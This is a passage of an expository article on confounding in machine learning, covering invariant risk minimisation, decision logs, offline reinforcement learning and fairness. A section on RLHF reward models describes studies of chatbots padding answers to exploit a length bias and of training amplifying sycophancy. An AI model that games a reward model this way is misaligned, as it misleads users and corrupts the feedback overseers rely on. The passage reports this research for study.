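X = α + Z + E        Y = β + aX + cZ + F        (Z and E have mean 0, variance 1)

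regression of Y on X within one hospital:
slope = a + c/2      intercept = β − cα/2
```

In a hospital that treats readily, a given dose is weaker evidence of a serious illness. So if Z confounds X and Y, the intercept falls as α rises, whereas without confounding (c = 0) it equals β and does not depend on α. The test fits a model of X and a model of Y in each hospital and checks whether the fitted coefficients are related across hospitals.

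This check treats each hospital as one data point, so a study needs many hospitals. It can miss confounding if the average of Z varies between hospitals as much as α does, because the two influences on the intercept then cancel and the coefficients are uncorrelated. It can also raise false alarms. For example, rich hospitals may treat more readily and have better baseline outcomes, which makes the coefficients correlated even though no hidden cause acts on patients within any hospital. Karlsson and Krijthe state that a rejection shows only that at least one of the assumptions is false.

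Reddy and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts*, go further and propose a number for the strength of confounding. Their first measure compares seeing with setting in both directions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they differ:

```
D₁ = KL( P(y|x), P(y|do(x)) )
D₂ = KL( P(x|y), P(x|do(y)) )
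confounding = 1 − exp(−min(D₁, D₂))
```

If X causes Y without confounding, D₁ is zero. If Y causes X without confounding, D₂ is zero. With a common cause, neither is zero in general. For the four models behind the running table, this gives

| Model | D₁ | D₂ | Confounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely causal | 0 | 0.193 | 0 |
| Mixed, effect 0.2 | 0.092 | 0.193 | 0.09 |
| Purely confounded | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.18 |
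| Mixed, sign reversed | 0.272 | 0.193 | 0.18 |

The measure ranks the first three sensibly. But it gives a purely confounded pair only 0.18 on a scale up to 1, because it also depends on how strong the association is. It also can't distinguish the last two, although one has a harmful effect and the other has none.

One of Reddy and Balasubramanian's measures of confounding needs P(y|do(x)) and P(x|do(y)), which they obtain from environments where something has set X, or Y, from outside. The effect of X could then be read directly from the environment where X was set. Their other measures need only shifts in the mechanisms, because a change in the confounder Z disturbs the distributions of X and Y together. These measures rely on stronger assumptions: the same graph holds everywhere, mechanisms change independently, and each mechanism changes in only some of the environments, so that X and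 Y would rarely shift together by coincidence.

### Invariant risk minimisation

An image classifier has no single X whose association an analyst could compare between hospitals, only thousands of pixels. In 2019 Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a training method that searches for stable associations itself, called invariant risk minimisation (IRM). The network consists of a part Φ, which turns the image into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. If R_e is the average error in environment e, the method is

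```
minimise     Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ)
subject to   w is the best possible classifier on the features Φ in every environment e
```

Ideally, signs of the disease pass the condition, while features such as a hospital's marks on an X-ray fail it because their link to the diagnosis differs between hospitals. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) notes that such criteria do not explicitly rely on a causal model, though causal models often motivate them.

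Finding the best classifier for every candidate Φ takes too much computation, so developers use an approximation called IRMv1. It fixes w at 1 and, for each environment, adds a penalty equal to the squared slope of the error at that point. A steep slope means that a different w would do better in that environment. In the best-known demonstration, Arjovsky and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that colour agreed with the label in 80% of one training set and 90% of another, but in only 10% of the test set. The shape agreed with the label 75% of the time in all three sets. A model trained in the ordinary way relied on colour and classified about 17% of the test images correctly, against about 67% for a model trained with IRMv1.

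A model can predict well without estimating a causal effect. In the hospital example, the difference in Y between the X groups is 0.6 in one hospital and 0.4 in the other. Ordinary training on equal numbers of patients from each gives 0.5, but setting X raises the probability of Y by only 0.2. No prediction based on X is best in both hospitals, so exact IRM has to ignore X, and in a mixed graph like this one it discards the causal effect along with the confounding.

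IRM can also keep features it should discard. In the simplest case, the environments do not differ in the right way, so a spurious feature looks invariant, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Too few environments cause a subtler failure. Suppose the images carry two hospital marks, and the first is strongly linked to the diagnosis in hospital A and weakly in hospital B, while the second is the reverse. The sum of the two marks may then predict the diagnosis equally well in both hospitals, and IRM accepts it until the data include a third hospital where neither link holds. Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues proved a general version for linear models: the method can rely on spurious features unless there are more environments than such features. An X-ray archive with a handful of hospitals and a great many marks falls far short of that condition.

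Large networks add another difficulty, because a network that fits every training image almost perfectly has almost no error left to reduce, so the slope in the penalty is close to zero whatever features it uses. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) found that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve invariance and overfits by relying on spurious features. The paper proposed extrapolating the penalty to environments more varied than those in the data, and tested this in small simulations and with large networks.

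Tests on realistic data have mostly been disappointing. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for models that must work across data sources, reviews a 2021 case study on natural language inference, the task in which crowd workers' word choices gave away the labels. IRM did little better than ordinary training there, and its performance depended on sample size and on how common and how strong the spurious correlation was. *From Approximation to Emergence* similarly concludes from DomainBed and WILDS, two benchmark collections for testing models on unfamiliar environments, that the choice of data, the way developers select the final model and the amount of tuning they allow each method can matter as much as the method itself. Tuning matters especially for IRM because developers have to set the weight of its penalty. If they tune on images from the training hospitals, they will tend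 to choose a weight near zero, since the spurious marks improve predictions there. To choose a better weight, they need images from a hospital where the marks are misleading.

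## Models trained on recorded human decisions

Often X is an action that somebody chose, such as a treatment, a loan or release on bail, and that person knew things that nobody wrote down. A model trained on the record learns from the choices without the reasons for them. Suppose that half of the patients with some disease are severe cases (Z = 1), that doctors give a drug (X = 1) to 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones, and that Y = 1 means death. The death rates are

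| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50% | 40% |
| Mild | 10% | 5% |

The drug lowers the risk in both groups, but in a log without severity it looks harmful:

```
treated patients:    0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.365
untreated patients:  0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1  = 0.14

treating everyone:   0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.225
treating no one:     0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1  = 0.30
```

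A system that picks the action with the lower recorded death rate will withhold the drug from everyone. It will predict that 14% of patients will die, but 30% will, compared with about 25% when doctors decide. The recorded rates are misleading because doctors sensibly gave the drug more often to sicker patients. The same kind of error made ventilation appear to cause deaths in the intensive-care study.

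New data won't necessarily correct the mistake. If the hospital adopts the policy and keeps updating its estimates, the death rate without the drug rises to 30%. The estimated death rate with the drug stays at 36.5% because nobody receives the drug any more, so the system continues to withhold it.

Tjandra and colleagues recommend testing an analysis on an invented treatment that has no effect. This can expose a faulty method, but if a computer assigns the treatment at random, it has no link to severity, and the analysis would pass even if severity confounded the results for the real drug. They also suggest a negative control, a real treatment that experts know to be useless. If doctors gave a useless vitamin mainly to severe cases, it would look harmful too, which would warn researchers that the drug's apparent harm may also come from severity.

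### Risk scores

In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients had a low risk of death, so that hospitals could treat them at home. A rule-learning program trained on the data produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. A neural network was the most accurate model, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because they could not inspect what it had learned.

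In this case, intensive care is a mediator (asthma → intensive care → survival), so the misleading rule can arise without a hidden common cause. The model correctly estimated the risk under customary care, but the hospital needed to know the risk if it sent the patient home, and the records contained few asthma patients who had been sent home. Deleting asthma from the model's inputs would remove the misleading rule but would not provide an estimate of that risk.

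*Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (Edmonds, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies scores that rank people for scarce help, such as housing. The score should estimate a person's risk of a bad outcome without help, but what happens without help is recorded only for people who got none. Caseworkers may also base their decisions on things they hear in conversation but never record, such as a history of domestic violence.

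The drug example has the same structure. The risk of death if no one were treated is 0.30, but only 14% of the untreated patients died. If the records include severity, inverse probability weighting counts each untreated severe case ten times and recovers the 0.30. If they don't, it counts every untreated patient twice and the estimate stays at 0.14.

Edmonds and colleagues let the weights vary within the limit Γ of the marginal sensitivity model, and then choose the score that has the best log-likelihood under the worst weights allowed. They restrict the weights further in two ways. The weighted group must match the whole population on the recorded characteristics. The hidden information must also have improved decisions on average, so the risk without help is at least as high as ordinary weighting suggests. For the drug example, with no recorded characteristics, this gives

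```
limit     weights         risk without the drug    robust score
Γ = 3     1.33 to 4       0.14 to 0.28             0.28
Γ = 9     1.11 to 10      0.14 to 0.52             0.50
```

The robust score is the value in the range closest to one half, because log-likelihood is worst when the outcome is as unpredictable as possible. The true limit is 9, since the odds of treatment are 9 to 1 for severe cases and even for patients overall. Using this limit therefore gives a score of 0.50, which is much too high, while a limit that is too low happens to give almost the right answer.

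In tests on 15 public datasets with simulated treatment decisions, the best limit was likewise often below the nominal one. With the strongest hidden cause, the method's calibration error (the average gap between predicted and actual risks) was 0.167, which was 28.9% lower than the 0.235 of a doubly robust method. A simpler robust method that used only the limit Γ did slightly better, at 0.163. The largest gain over the simpler method, 9.8%, came with a weaker hidden cause. With no hidden cause, the robust scores were worse than ordinary weighting, with errors of 0.074 at best against 0.061. With the strongest hidden cause, they were also barely better than a score that gives everyone a risk of one half, so the method mostly prevents confident errors.

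### Outcomes that only some decisions reveal

In a bail decision, X = 1 means that the judge releases the defendant, and Y = 1 means that the defendant fails to return to court. Nobody can observe Y for a defendant in jail, which Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named the selective labels problem in 2017. Suppose that, among defendants with similar files, a judge releases those whose families came to the hearing, and most of them return to court. A model trained on the released defendants will give the whole group a low risk, including those whose families did not come.

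Differences between judges help, because many courts assign cases to whichever judge is on duty. A made-up example has two judges who each see 100 comparable defendants:

| | Released | Fail to return |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 60 | 10 |

The judge can serve as an instrument. The lenient judge releases 30 more people and has 8 more failures, so the people whom only the lenient judge would release have a failure rate of 8/30, or 27%. As with the invitation letters, this holds only if the instrument never works in reverse, meaning that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would.

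To evaluate a model, an analyst can start with the 90 defendants the lenient judge released and remove the 30 that the model ranks as riskiest. If those 30 include 11 of the 18 failures, 7 failures remain among the other 60, compared with 10 for the strict judge at the same release rate. This comparison uses only recorded outcomes. It requires the judges to have comparable caseloads, but they don't have to rank defendants alike.

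Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used this method in a 2018 study of bail decisions in New York City. They estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Comparing judges can only test the effect of making a lenient judge stricter. Claims about releasing people whom nearly all judges detain depend on the assumption that detained defendants resemble released ones with the same file.

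### Learning a policy from a log

Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions that earn a high reward. A bandit is its simplest problem, a choice between actions where only the immediate reward matters. In 2015 Elias Bareinboim, Andrew Forney and Judea Pearl described a bandit with a hidden common cause. A casino has found that its customers' choice between two slot machines depends on whether they are drunk and whether the machines are blinking, and it sets the payouts accordingly. The four situations are equally common, and the asterisk marks the machine that the customer would choose:

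| Chance of winning | Sober, not blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, not blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 10%* | 50% | 40% | 20%* |
| Machine 2 | 50% | 10%* | 20%* | 40% |

In the example, customers who choose their own machine win 15% of the time on either one. When an inspector assigns machines at random, customers win 30% of the time on either one, which satisfies the law. Customers who notice which machine they are about to choose, and then play the other one, win 45% of the time. The machine they were about to choose is evidence about the hidden situation, and an ordinary randomised trial does not use this information.

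In the drug example, a trial could record what the doctor intended before a coin toss decided the treatment:

```
                              with the drug     without the drug
doctor would treat:           0.365             0.46
doctor would not treat:       0.085             0.14
```

The log contains only 0.365 and 0.14. The other two numbers require the experiment, and they reveal that the drug helps both groups.

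A learner that can experiment may still want to use an old log to save time, a setting that *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* calls causal offline-to-online learning. The method it describes builds on the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB), which always tries the action that could still turn out best. The table gives the survival rates that a learner could start from:

| | Rate in the log | Bounds without assumptions | True rate if everyone gets it |
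|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.635 | 0.318 to 0.818 | 0.775 |
| No drug | 0.86 | 0.43 to 0.93 | 0.70 |

A learner that relies on the survival rates in the log tries "no drug" first, observes a rate of 0.70 and stops, because the log's rate for the drug is 0.635. A learner that starts from the upper bounds also tries "no drug" first, but 0.70 is below the drug's upper bound of 0.818, so it tries the drug too and finds a rate of 0.775. The bounds can still make some tests unnecessary. For example, if a third treatment saved 85% of patients, the learner could rule out the drug without testing it.

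*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) applies causal reasoning to problems with continuous actions, such as controlling a robot's joints. It uses the confounded log to build extra rewards that guide a learner while it experiments. Standard methods can fail in such problems even when a skilled policy generated the log and tried a good range of actions.

Offline reinforcement learning cannot run experiments. Many of its methods are pessimistic, meaning that they choose the policy with the highest lower confidence limit on its reward. This protects against errors from small samples but not against confounding. With a large log, the confidence limits for survival approach 0.635 with the drug and 0.86 without it, so the pessimistic choice is to withhold the drug. Using the lower ends of the no-assumption bounds, 0.318 and 0.43, leads to the same choice.

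Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, correct for confounding before applying pessimism. They combine instruments and proxies from several datasets, each of which may lack something that another contains, to identify the rewards in the setting where the policy will run. They mention that doctors withdraw treatment when dying patients move to comfort care, so a policy trained on the records may learn to withdraw it from other patients. For simple model classes, the gap between their policy and the best one shrinks in proportion to 1/√N with N cases. This guarantee needs the same kind of untestable completeness condition as other proxy methods, and the evidence that the method works comes from numerical experiments.

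In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a policy with access to a proxy for the hidden cause earned more reward than a standard policy in simulated confounded bandits, and the gap widened as the confounding got stronger. But a proxy isn't always enough. Suppose the drug log includes a severity label that is right 80% of the time. Among patients labelled severe, 39% of the treated and 22% of the untreated die. Among those labelled mild, 29% of the treated and 11% of the untreated die. A policy that compares death rates within each label would still withhold the drug from everyone.

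Without instruments or proxies, an analyst can still use a sensitivity model to get a range for each policy's value. If that range is wide, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises against trusting the evaluation until further data resolve the confounding.

### Copying the expert

Imitation learning trains a model to copy an expert's decisions instead of estimating rewards. If the data omit severity, a model that imitates the doctors can only learn to treat half of all patients at random. The death rate is then 26.25%, slightly above the doctors' 25.25% because treatment is no longer matched to the patient. This is still well below the 30% that results from choosing treatments by comparing outcomes.

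A model trained on recorded human decisions can also fail when the data include every confounder. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine named this problem causal confusion in 2019. Their example is a driving model whose input includes a brake indicator on the dashboard. A pedestrian in the road (Z) makes the driver brake, and the indicator (X) comes on. A moment later, the pedestrian is still there and the driver is still braking (Y). The indicator predicts braking well but doesn't cause it. A model that relies on the indicator will continue to brake once it has started, but it may not start when a pedestrian appears.

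De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the model's inputs, for instance as a symbol on the screen of Atari games. The resulting models predicted the expert's recorded actions well but played worse than models without that information. To fix this, they trained a policy that could switch each input on or off, then found the right combination by asking the expert about selected situations or by letting the policy act and recording its reward. Both methods require collecting data beyond the original recordings.

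### Reward models and the length of an answer

Chatbot developers train on recorded human choices too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to score highly on the reward model. X may be the length of a response and Y the preference. Responses with more useful content are often longer and more often preferred, so useful content can be a common cause Z of both X and Y.

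*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates preferences that depend only on an answer's content. Length shares a cause with content, and the reward model receives only a noisy measurement of content. Regression therefore gives length a weight of about 0.53, although its true effect is zero, and a chatbot could exploit this weight by padding its answers. A corrected model gives length a weight of about zero. The correction is easy to justify in the simulation because length has no effect by construction, but real raters may like long answers for their own sake.

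Real comparisons may barely separate quality from length. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), a benchmark of human quality judgments, the output built to be better was also longer in 99.3% of pairs, and people chose it 66.9% of the time. The researchers then reversed the length difference in some pairs and asked returning annotators to judge them again. This still doesn't isolate the effect of length, because regenerating an answer to meet a word count may also change its quality.

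*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measures what a trained reward model responds to by having a language model edit the answers. For example, a gloomy answer with typing errors might score 0.2, and a cheerful rewrite that also fixes the errors might score 0.9. The difference of 0.7 combines the effects of tone and errors. If rewriting the cheerful answer to be gloomy again leaves the errors fixed and gives a score of 0.5, the effect of tone is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The method assumes that the side effects of rewriting are the same in both directions and add to the score without interacting with the tone. Reber and colleagues found that comparing answers with and without a feature can give seriously misleading results for leading reward models. Part of the reported preference for length may come from such comparisons.

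### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users when it should correct them. A common explanation is that human raters reward agreement. But users are often right, and in those cases a rater who prefers accurate answers will also prefer agreement. Whether the user is right is therefore a common cause of the chatbot's agreement and the rater's preference.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded responses in three preference datasets and separated them by type of claim. The table gives, in percentage points, the probability that the preferred response is the more agreeable one minus the probability that it is the less agreeable one.

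| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the overall preference for agreement occurs where agreement is appropriate. The exception is Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote on answers. There, the preference is strongest for invalid moral claims, so validity cannot explain it. But the preference doesn't isolate the effect of agreement either, because the two answers usually come from different models and differ in many other ways. The datasets also differ in who the raters are and what the researchers ask of them.

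Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) come closer to an experiment in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They used only prompts in which the user suggests something false. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that agree with the user and 64 that correct the user, then scored the answers with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The instructions may also have changed the tone or length of the answers, so agreement may not account for the whole difference.

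They also derive how training amplifies such a gap. In the standard formulation, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(βr), where r is its reward and β is the strength of the optimisation. If all agreeing answers have one reward and all correcting answers another, then

```
new odds of agreeing = old odds × exp(β × reward gap)

example:  old odds 0.3/0.7,  β = 2,  reward gap 0.5
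          new odds = 0.429 × 2.718 = 1.165,  so agreement rises from 30% to 54%
```

Subtracting 0.5 from the reward of every agreeing answer would keep agreement at 30%. Shapira and colleagues sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others. They conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. The rater's false belief would then cause both the claim in the prompt and the preference for an answer that repeats it.

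### Removing one feature at a time

Several recent methods try to train reward models that ignore such features. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has a language model improve or degrade one relevant quality of an answer, such as factual accuracy, and adds the edited pairs to the training data. This approach assumes that the true reward depends only on the qualities the developers count as relevant.

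Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, instead divide the model's internal features into a "causal" part, which predicts the reward, and a "non-causal" part, which is penalized during training for predicting it. To test the method, they inserted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, the phrase appeared equally often before both. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for a standard reward model and by 1.7 points for theirs.

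The result is impressive, since always choosing the answer with the phrase, and guessing when both or neither had it, would have been right for 80% of the training pairs. But the training procedure can't justify the labels given to the two parts. The phrase predicts preference in the training data, so nothing in the objective identifies it as non-causal. The improvement more likely comes from a penalty on how much information the "causal" part may retain, since a rival method with that kind of penalty alone lost only 4.0 points. The phrase also has little to do with agreeing with false beliefs. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) uses a more direct test, with answers that are flattering but wrong, and again finds standard reward models vulnerable.

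Removing a feature from the reward can shift the problem elsewhere. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty on length. Average answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (pieces of words), but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on the open-ended questions of TriviaQA fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Neither change occurred in runs without the penalty. A likely mechanism is that short answers leave less room for hedging, which reward models tend to score lower. The two-input regression had a similar difficulty, because inputs that share information can substitute for one another.

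Lamparth and colleagues prove that a fixed set of test answers may not distinguish a successful correction from a shift to another unwanted feature or an overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer. The difference appears only in the answers a chatbot gives after training on the corrected reward. They reviewed 30 published correction methods and found that none had enough reported evidence to establish success. They recommend tracking length, confidence and sycophancy together in the newly trained chatbot, but this would miss any unwanted features that aren't measured.

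### Disparities between groups

Models trained on past loans, hiring decisions or prison sentences may reproduce differences between groups. Let X now be group membership and Y a lender's decision. A gap in approval rates can have three parts. The direct part comes from X → Y, as when the lender treats otherwise identical applicants differently. The indirect part runs through a mediator M, such as income. The spurious part comes from a common cause Z, such as a family's region of origin, which is related to both group membership and access to credit. Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim gave a formula for separating these parts in 2018, and *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) develops it further.

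Suppose that the probability of approval is 0.3 + 0.1x + 0.2m + 0.2z. M is 1 for 40% of group 0 and 50% of group 1, whatever the region, and the difference is an effect of group membership. Z is 1 for 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1. Changing one thing at a time gives

```
group 0 as it is:                    0.30 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 0.54
lender treats them as group 1:       0.40 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 0.64    direct    +0.10
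incomes also as in group 1:          0.40 + 0.10 + 0.16 = 0.66    indirect  +0.02
regions also as in group 1:          0.40 + 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.54    spurious  −0.12
```

The last line shows group 1 as it is. The approval rates are equal, yet the lender favours group 1 by ten percentage points. *Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis* (2024) reports a similar case in American home-loan data, where the overall gap is zero, the direct effect of race is 3% and the spurious effect is about −1.7%. These effects do not add up to the overall gap, so the estimates are probably off by a percentage point or more.

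Hidden common causes make the split uncertain, so *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) calculates bounds for each part, using reoffending risk scores as its example.

Many audits check a model's error rates. Equalized odds requires that, among people who would repay, the model rejects the same share of each group, and likewise among people who would default. A lender that predicts repayment perfectly meets this requirement because it makes no errors in either group, even if one group repays less often because employers discriminate against it.

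Different causal graphs can also produce the same error rates. Suppose a lender approves everyone from one neighbourhood and no one else, and 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 live there. If landlords exclude people because of their group, the graph is X → M → Y and the approval gap of 0.6 is indirect. If the neighbourhood reflects the family's origins, which also determine the group, the graph is X ← M → Y and the gap is spurious. Both graphs can produce the same records of group, repayment and approval, so they cannot be told apart by their error rates.

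In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) simulated 10,000 credit applicants. In both a baseline version and one where gender affected decisions only through factors they had declared acceptable, 32.1% of men and 25.5% of women were approved, and an equalized odds check flagged both about equally. They propose measuring how many decisions would change if gender changed along forbidden paths only. This measure was 0.43 with direct discrimination, but it fell to 0.012 when they left the arrow from gender to the decision out of the assumed graph, so an auditor using that graph would have missed the discrimination.

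Researchers disagree about which parts of a gap between groups are unfair. Traag and Waltman (2024), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, define a bias as an unjustified direct effect, and a disparity as any effect along a path that contains such a bias. A purely spurious gap is neither, because group membership did not cause it. *Fair Enough?* (2023) likewise notes that spurious effects originate before the group attribute and do not follow from it.

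*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) requires every part of the gap, including the spurious part, to be zero unless it falls under "business necessity", a legal notion that lets employers and lenders use criteria they need. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) calls the spurious part "spurious discrimination". If a region is poor because earlier governments neglected the people who lived there, calling the region's influence harmless may excuse an old injustice, though a lender may reply that it did not cause the neglect.

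The indirect part is equally contentious. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, an American court found that the company's demand for a high-school diploma disadvantaged applicants of some races and was not justified by the needs of the business. In Traag and Waltman's terms, the company had a diploma bias that produced a racial disparity in hiring, without a direct racial bias. If the job had required a diploma, the demand would have been justified, though unequal access to schools could still have made the outcome unfair. Traag and Waltman hold that data cannot settle whether an effect is justified, because that is an ethical question.
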